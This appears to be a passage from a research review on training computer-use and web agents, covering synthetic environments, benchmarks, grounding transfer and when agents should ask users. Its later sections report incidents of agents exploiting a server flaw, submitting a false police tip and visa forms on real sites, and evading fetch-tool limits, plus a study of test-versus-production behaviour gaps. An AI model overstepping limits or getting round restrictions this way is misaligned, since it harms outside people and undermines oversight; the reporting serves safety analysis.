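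PC Agent-E's score on OSWorld rose only from 11.1% to 14.9%, but this understates what it learned. It completed about 37 of the 339 possible tasks, up from 15, but was credited for giving up on 19 impossible ones, down from 26.

PC Agent-E's score on the Windows benchmark fell from 36.0% to 31.4% when the step limit rose from 30 to 50. He et al. found that the agent often failed to detect that it had finished a task, and its extra actions undid correct work. Over 90% of the recordings had at most 15 steps, so the agent had few long examples to learn from.

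### Actions recovered from videos

Tutorial videos show people using software, but without a log of their clicks and keystrokes. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, trained models to infer the missing actions, using OpenCUA recordings with known actions. One model finds when each action happens, and another infers details such as the click position or the typed text. GPT-5 then writes a thought for each action, based on the screen before and after it and the narration around that time.

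This produced 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos, but the models recover some actions much better than others:

| Action | Share of actions found | Share with correct details |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll | 80% | 74% |
| Click | 76% | 71% |
| Type text | 64% | 67% |
| Drag | 52% | 37% |
| Press a key | 8% | 36% |

(The two columns come from different samples, and the second rests on only 22 drags and 47 key presses.)

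The videos are weakest on key presses and drags, which are among the actions that matter more on a desktop than on the web. The average trajectory has 39 steps, and about a third of the recovered details are wrong, so hardly any trajectory can be correct throughout. Lu and colleagues therefore use the videos only for the first stage of training and use cleaner human recordings for the second.

Even so, the videos helped. A 7-billion-parameter model completed 9.3% of OSWorld-Verified tasks (about 34) after the second stage alone and 15.8% (about 58) after both stages, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With half of the video data, it completed 13.3%. The first stage also included some grounding examples, so part of the gain may come from those.

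*TongUI* uses an existing agent, UI-TARS, to recover the actions instead of training a special model. It gives UI-TARS the screenshot and a rough description of the step, and takes the action the agent proposes. If the agent fails on a step, the pipeline splits the trajectory there, which is one reason so many of the resulting trajectories have only one to three steps. Trajectories this short are probably more useful for learning to click than for learning to plan, and TongUI's main tests mostly cover grounding and single steps.

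### Turning software into a training environment

*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) used coding agents to install and configure 200 programs, from office software to tools for astronomy and medicine. The agents often declared a program ready when it was stuck on a setup screen or contained placeholder data, so a second agent inspected screenshots and logs and sent back a list of faults.

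The setup scripts also contain answers that the judge can use. In one task, the agent has to add up an operator's flight time for October. The script lists two flights, of 45 and 90 minutes, so the judge can check the agent's answer against the correct total of 135. Aggarwal and colleagues found that people agreed with this judge more often than with checks written as programs.

A 2-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,000 successful trajectories from a larger model outperformed models twice its size. It also improved on programs absent from its training data, which is the desktop equivalent of transfer to new websites.

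CUA-Gym uses programs to check the results. It has 32,112 tasks in 16 desktop applications and 94 synthetic web applications. To make a task, one agent builds two copies of the environment, one in its starting state and one with the task completed. A second agent writes the checking program without seeing the first agent's scripts, because otherwise the program might test for the first agent's method. The pipeline keeps the task only if the program scores the starting state 0 and the completed state 1. Models then review the tasks, and a teacher attempts them to confirm that they are possible.

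Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on 10,858 of these tasks with a variant of GRPO. The smaller one improved from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified and the larger from 62.2% to 72.6%. The gains seem to come from reinforcement learning, because the smaller model scored about 53% after fine-tuning on Claude's successful trajectories, slightly below its score before any training. Some of its largest gains were in spreadsheets and the code editor.

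These results are limited because each of the larger runs happened only once. CUA-Gym's desktop applications also overlap with OSWorld's, so the results mostly show transfer to new tasks in familiar software. The checks test only the final state, so an agent that deletes a document and then recreates it gets full marks.

Virtual machines are expensive to run at this scale. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers cheaper copies of OSWorld's desktop that don't need them. As with training on replicas of the test websites, gains from training on these copies may partly reflect familiarity with the test environment.

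### Grounding carries over from websites

AutoWebWorld's training data comes entirely from synthetic websites, but Wu and colleagues also tested their models on desktop screenshots. ScreenSpot-V2 gives these results before and after training:

| Target | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop icons | 38.6% → 40.0% | 65.7% → 72.1% |
| Desktop text | 73.2% → 80.4% | 86.1% → 89.7% |
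| Web icons | 60.1% → 66.5% | 79.8% → 78.3% |
| Web text | 63.7% → 71.8% | 91.9% → 92.3% |

The larger model improved on desktop icons but did slightly worse on web icons. The desktop gain could be luck, because the percentages are consistent with a test of 140 desktop icons, which would make the gain only nine icons. The smaller model gained two desktop icons.

ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software, is better evidence. Both models gained more than four points on it. The larger model improved more on text (39.8% to 46.1%) than on icons (6.6% to 8.8%). That makes sense, because a text label reads the same on a website and in a program, while professional software has many icons of its own.

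Better grounding doesn't necessarily make an agent better at whole tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and one of the smaller OpenCUA models score 87.0% and 88.5% on the grounding benchmark ScreenSpot-V2, but they complete 3.9% and 23.0% of OSWorld tasks, respectively. He and colleagues examined 50 tasks that PC Agent-E completed and its base model failed, and found that the improvement came mainly from planning, with no significant change in grounding.

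### Multi-step skill is harder to trace

The closest thing to a test of transfer from desktop to browser is Wu and colleagues' evaluation of OpenCUA-7B on nine live WebVoyager sites. It completed 16.7% of the tasks, compared with 5.6% for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 9.8% for TongUI-7B, which has the same base. As with AutoWebWorld's own gain, learning the action format may explain much of the difference. OpenCUA's recordings also cover about 190 websites, so its training was not limited to desktop software. The site percentages imply that 26 of its 59 successes were on the Cambridge Dictionary site, where many tasks require little more than looking up a word.

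Training improved PC Agent-E much more in some Windows applications than in others. After training, it completed about 17 of the 30 tasks in the Chrome and Edge browsers, up from 8, but only two of the 42 in LibreOffice, up from none. Its teacher had completed only one of the LibreOffice tasks, so PC Agent-E could learn little from it there.

CUA-Gym has some evidence in the other direction. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on Claude's successful trajectories, apparently only from the synthetic web applications, and tested them on OSWorld-Verified. Models trained on 3,000 trajectories did modestly better when the trajectories covered 80 applications rather than 10. Doubling the number of trajectories over the same 80 applications helped considerably more. This suggests that practice in web applications can improve desktop performance, though some OSWorld tasks take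 place in a browser. The larger gain from adding trajectories also fits poorly with Awadallah and colleagues' view that a variety of environments matters more than the amount of data.

The finished CUA-Gym models also improved on WebArena, one from 40.8% to 44.5% and the other from 54.0% to 56.0%, though either gain could be due to chance. The models had also trained on 94 web applications, so the result shows at most that skill carries over from some synthetic sites to others. A clearer test would train one model only on websites and another only on desktop programs other than browsers, then evaluate both on live websites and on the OSWorld tasks that don't use a browser.

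## Ordinary browsing that the main benchmarks leave out

People want web agents for errands such as renewing library books, booking a room or changing a delivery address. The main live benchmarks consist largely of lookups on popular public sites, so a gain on them is only indirect evidence about such errands. Small trained agents score much lower on less common tasks, although part of the drop comes from stricter scoring. Training on synthetic sites with user accounts helps, at least on those same sites. It is harder to test whether an agent stops to ask the user a question at the right time, because most tests have no user to ask.

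### A benchmark of rarer tasks

Fara-1.5-9B completes 86.6% of WebVoyager tasks but only 32.3% of those in WebTailBench v1.5, the updated version of Microsoft's benchmark of job applications, shopping lists and other less common tasks. For v1.5, Awadallah and colleagues revised 270 tasks to replace old dates and reduce ambiguity. They also changed how the judge scores an agent that stops at a page asking for the customer's details. The original judge marked agents down for this, so an agent could score higher by inventing a name and address. Stopping there now counts as success if the agent can't legitimately continue without information it doesn't have.

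The benchmark has two scores. Process success credits the right steps up to that point, and outcome success also requires the right final result:

| Model | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 48.8% | 24.1% |
| Fara-1.5-9B | 64.5% | 32.3% |
| Fara-1.5-27B | 72.9% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 with marked screenshots | 69.2% | 45.1% |
| Teacher (GPT-5.4) | 79.6% | 57.4% |

Only half of the attempts that Fara-1.5-9B carries out well also end in the right result, compared with 72% for its teacher. This may be because the filter for live training data used the process score, so the student may have trained on some careful attempts that ended badly. But OpenAI's o3, which had no such training, shows the same pattern (it carries out 69.5% of attempts well and gets the right result in 35.0%), so the pattern may just be typical of weaker models.

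The 54-point gap between scores on WebVoyager and WebTailBench probably exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because WebVoyager's judge is lenient. At the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured, the judge would pass about 69% of attempts by an agent that really succeeds 32% of the time, which would account for roughly two thirds of the gap. This is a rough estimate because those error rates come from a different benchmark and an older agent.

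The tasks seem to be harder for web agents in general. The teacher's score also drops, from 93.4% to 57.4%, and the student fails 1.6 times as often as the teacher on these tasks, compared with twice as often on WebVoyager.

Even WebTailBench tasks often end before the errand is done. An agent booking a hotel can succeed by reaching the page where the guest's name is entered. The benchmark doesn't test whether the agent would then pay correctly or notice wrong dates on the confirmation.

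The main benchmarks also include few vague instructions or obscure sites. Fara-1.5's training tasks include deliberately ambiguous requests, but the updated benchmark has fewer of them, and Xue and colleagues removed ambiguous tasks from Online-Mind2Web. Some of the best evidence on less familiar sites is still WebGym's test on unseen websites, where the trained agent completed 42.9% of tasks.

### Logging in and changing data

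Fara-1.5-9B, which was trained on Awadallah and colleagues' six synthetic services, completed 71.8% of test tasks on them, compared with 18.8% for Fara-7B. The newer agent nearly matched its teacher on streaming (75.0% against 76.0%) but trailed it by 19 points on a marketplace called Stay (56.0% against 75.0%). Because the training and test tasks come from the same six sites, these scores only show transfer to new tasks on familiar sites. They are weak evidence of how well the agent would handle a real inbox with a different layout and years of mail.

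*WebHarbor* measures the effect of the login step. WebArena normally starts with the agent already logged in. The WebHarbor team ran the same 226 tasks again without automatic login and put the user name and password in the instruction. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| Agent | Already logged in | Has to log in | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-VL-4B | 39 (17.3%) | 35 (15.5%) | 4 |
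| After fine-tuning | 59 (26.1%) | 48 (21.2%) | 11 |
| After RL on live sites (OpenWebRL) | 46 (20.4%) | 38 (16.8%) | 8 |
| After RL on replicas (WebHarbor) | 65 (28.8%) | 59 (26.1%) | 6 |

The counts are too small to support the team's claim that practice with logins explains its agent's results, and the untrained model lost the fewest tasks. The WebHarbor agent lost six tasks on the forum and five in the store's management system, but gained five on the other three sites. Having to log in can't have made those tasks easier, so the gains are presumably noise. Only one of the differences between agents in the last column is larger than those five tasks.

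Logging in with a supplied password is also the easy case. A real site may send a code to the user's phone, and many users would rather log in themselves and then hand over the browser.

The evidence on purchases and other changes to stored data is similarly thin. On WebArena, the WebHarbor agent beat OpenWebRL by 21.4 points on transactions, but that could be as few as three tasks out of 14. On WebHarbor's own test, the agent led by 13.3 points on tasks that need a login and 10.8 on tasks that change data. But its overall lead on both benchmarks comes mostly from OpenWebRL getting worse during training.

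### Long attempts and long tasks

Awadallah and colleagues found that success falls more steeply in longer attempts on Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench than on WebVoyager. Larger models succeed more often and take fewer steps on average.

This doesn't show that longer tasks are harder, because the number of steps includes unnecessary ones the agent took. Suppose every task needs ten steps, and the agent either finishes in ten or repeats actions until it reaches a limit of 100. All the short attempts would succeed and all the long ones would fail, even though the tasks are equally long. It would be better to group tasks by the number of steps a person needs, as Online-Mind2Web does for its difficulty levels.

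If wandering is the main problem, developers should help the agent notice that it is stuck, whereas if the problem is length itself, users could split a long errand into parts. Training data may contribute to both problems, since most recorded trajectories are short. The trajectories used to train Fara-7B averaged 6.9 steps, while a grocery order with 20 items could easily take 60.

### When to stop and ask

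A wrong purchase is harder to undo than a wrong answer, so developers train agents to pause before irreversible steps. Fara-7B's training taught it never to go past such a point. Fara-1.5 can continue once the user agrees, so it also has to learn when it needs to ask. Awadallah and colleagues classify each task by three questions:

- Has the user given permission for the irreversible step, such as submitting a form?
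- Does the instruction include all the details of the task, such as the dates of a flight?
- Has the user supplied the personal data the site requires, such as an email address?

A model answers these questions from the instruction and the screenshots, since the required fields may not be known until the agent reaches the form. The answers produce eight cases:

| Permission | Details | Personal data | What the agent should do |
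|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Ask for everything the form requires, then ask before submitting |
| No | Yes | No | Fill in the details, ask for what is missing, then ask before submitting |
| No | No | Yes | Fill in the personal data, ask for what is missing, then ask before submitting |
| No | Yes | Yes | Fill in everything, then ask before submitting |
| Yes | No | No | Ask for what is missing, then submit |
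| Yes | Yes | No | Fill in what the user supplied, then submit |
| Yes | No | Yes | Ask for what is missing, then submit |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fill in everything and submit without pausing |

Suppose a library user writes, "Book the largest study room at Eastgate for Friday from 2 to 4." The instruction gives the booking details but no personal data or permission to submit the form. The agent should choose the room and time, ask for a name if the form requires one, and check with the user before it clicks "Confirm". If the user had added "You can submit it", the agent could skip the final check. The expected behaviour in that case doesn't include asking for a name, which seems odd for a booking. Presumably the agent should still ask if the form requires one.

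A simulated user answers the teacher's questions during recording, but on live sites the pipeline ends the attempt if a question could lead to a real purchase, message or final booking. The student can therefore learn from the live trajectories to ask, but not what to do after the user approves a purchase. The synthetic sites can supply examples of that step, because the agent can complete the purchase there without consequences.

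Awadallah and colleagues report that all three sizes of Fara-1.5 stop at critical points about as often as Fara-7B did. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how often the models stop when they don't need to. An agent that asked before every click would never make an unauthorized purchase, but its user would soon give up on it or start approving requests without reading them.

### What a test without a user misses

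Live benchmarks provide little information about either mistake, because the harness gives Fara-1.5 the same fixed reply whether its question is necessary or pointless. WebTailBench's judge therefore gives no credit for asking the user, though it does accept a proper stop. GPT-5.4 and the agents that use marked screenshots can't ask, because the harness removes that action from their list.

These tests also don't show how an agent handles a real user's answer to its question. The user might change the request, answer only half of the question or reply an hour later, after the page has expired. A simulated user could cover some of this, as it already does during training. For example, a benchmark could leave one necessary detail out of some instructions, let the agent ask for it, and count missed and unnecessary questions separately.

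### Harm to people outside the test

Mistakes on live websites can also affect people who have nothing to do with the test. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
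- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches pages

Some cases involved the websites of US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

One of these cases involved a setup much like InSTA's, in which a model writes tasks for websites and an agent attempts them. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" on July 18. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip through the page's form. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October.

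The instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's post, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Many data pipelines rely on similar lists of prohibited actions, and any such list can have gaps. Fara-1.5's check on questions might not have helped either, because it only works if the agent asks before acting. A judge could have kept the trajectory out of the training data, but only after the agent had sent the tip.

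Claude agents also filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that none had been processed when the problem was discovered. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load. If so, a synthetic site protects outsiders only when the agent cannot reach the real one.

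It is unclear how common such incidents are. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed. But even a low rate matters when developers collect training data on live sites. If an agent submitted a form it shouldn't have in one of every 10,000 attempts, collecting a dataset the size of BrowserForge's (203,238 trajectories) would result in about 20 such submissions.

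Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring catches these behaviours. A developer who needs live pages could instead have the harness block requests that send data to a site. That would also break some searches and filters, but it wouldn't depend on the model following instructions.

### Evidence from real use

The most direct evidence would come from people using agents for their own errands. Awadallah and colleagues mention internal user studies in which people had smoother interactions and better control over their tasks, but give no figures.

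*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compares tests with real use more directly. It examines how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, raising it if the stated purpose was correct and lowering it if it was wrong.

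The study is a reason not to assume that an agent will stop as often in real use as in a test, though it isn't specific to web agents. It also suggests that agents may misbehave less often for ordinary users than incidents during evaluations, such as Anthropic's, would imply.

A field study could give people two versions of a web agent, one from before training and one from after, in random order, to use for their own errands. The study should record whether users accepted each result, how often the agent interrupted them, and whether it did anything they didn't want.

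Rare mistakes would require the most data to measure. If an agent completes 300 tasks without an unwanted purchase, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of tasks). At that rate, someone who gave the agent ten errands a week would get about five unwanted purchases a year.
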